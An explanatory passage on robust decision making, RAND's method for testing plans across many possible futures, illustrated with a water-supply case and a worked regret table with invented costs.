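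People who disagree about a probability can still agree about what to do. One sceptic thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity would die as to a 25 percent chance, because both risks were far too high.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed robust decision making, a method for situations where people can't agree on probabilities. Analysts start with a plan rather than a forecast. They use a computer model to test the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. Then they try to improve the plan so that it fails less often. They ask only at the end how likely the conditions that made the original plan fail would have to be to justify the cost of the improvement.

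In the 2000s, RAND researchers tested a water agency's plan against many possible futures. The agency served the Inland Empire, a dry region east of Los Angeles, and planned to meet growing demand by using more groundwater and recycled water. The plan did badly when three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. Using water more efficiently and capturing more storm water made the plan work in many more futures, and the agency didn't have to decide which climate model was right.

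A simplified version with invented costs, in billions of dollars, shows how the comparison works.

| Plan | Wet future | Slightly drier | Much drier | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current plan | 2 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Build everything now | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Save water now, build later if needed | 3 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 1 |

A plan's regret is how much more it costs than the cheapest plan for the future that occurs. In the much drier future, keeping the current plan costs 8 billion, while building everything now, the cheapest plan, costs 5 billion, so the current plan's regret is 3 billion. The step-by-step plan is never the cheapest, but its regret is at most 1 billion in any of the futures.

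The analysts can then reintroduce probabilities. If the wet and slightly drier futures are equally likely, the step-by-step plan has the lowest expected cost when the chance of the much drier future is between about 23 and 78 percent. Two officials who put that chance at 30 and 70 percent can therefore support the same plan without agreeing on the probability. If one of them put it at 5 percent, they would disagree about which plan to choose.

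The choice of which futures to include can affect the result as much as probabilities would. If analysts add an extreme drought in which the three plans would cost 15, 6 and 10 billion, the largest regret of the step-by-step plan rises to 4 billion, and building everything now becomes the most robust option. A drought with a one-in-a-million chance is a poor reason to spend the extra money, but analysts who leave it out because it is so unlikely are making a judgement about probability.

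Testing plans in a model is most useful for 2050 decisions such as where to build a reservoir or how to fund a pension, because a model can represent the futures that matter for them. A model of water supply assumes that there will be people who need water. If humanity is extinct, every reservoir plan fails equally, so the possibility of extinction gives no reason to choose one over another. It matters only when comparing actions that could change the risk of extinction, such as limits on dangerous research. Comparing those actions requires estimating how likely extinction would be with and without each one, and testing in a model cannot replace that estimate.
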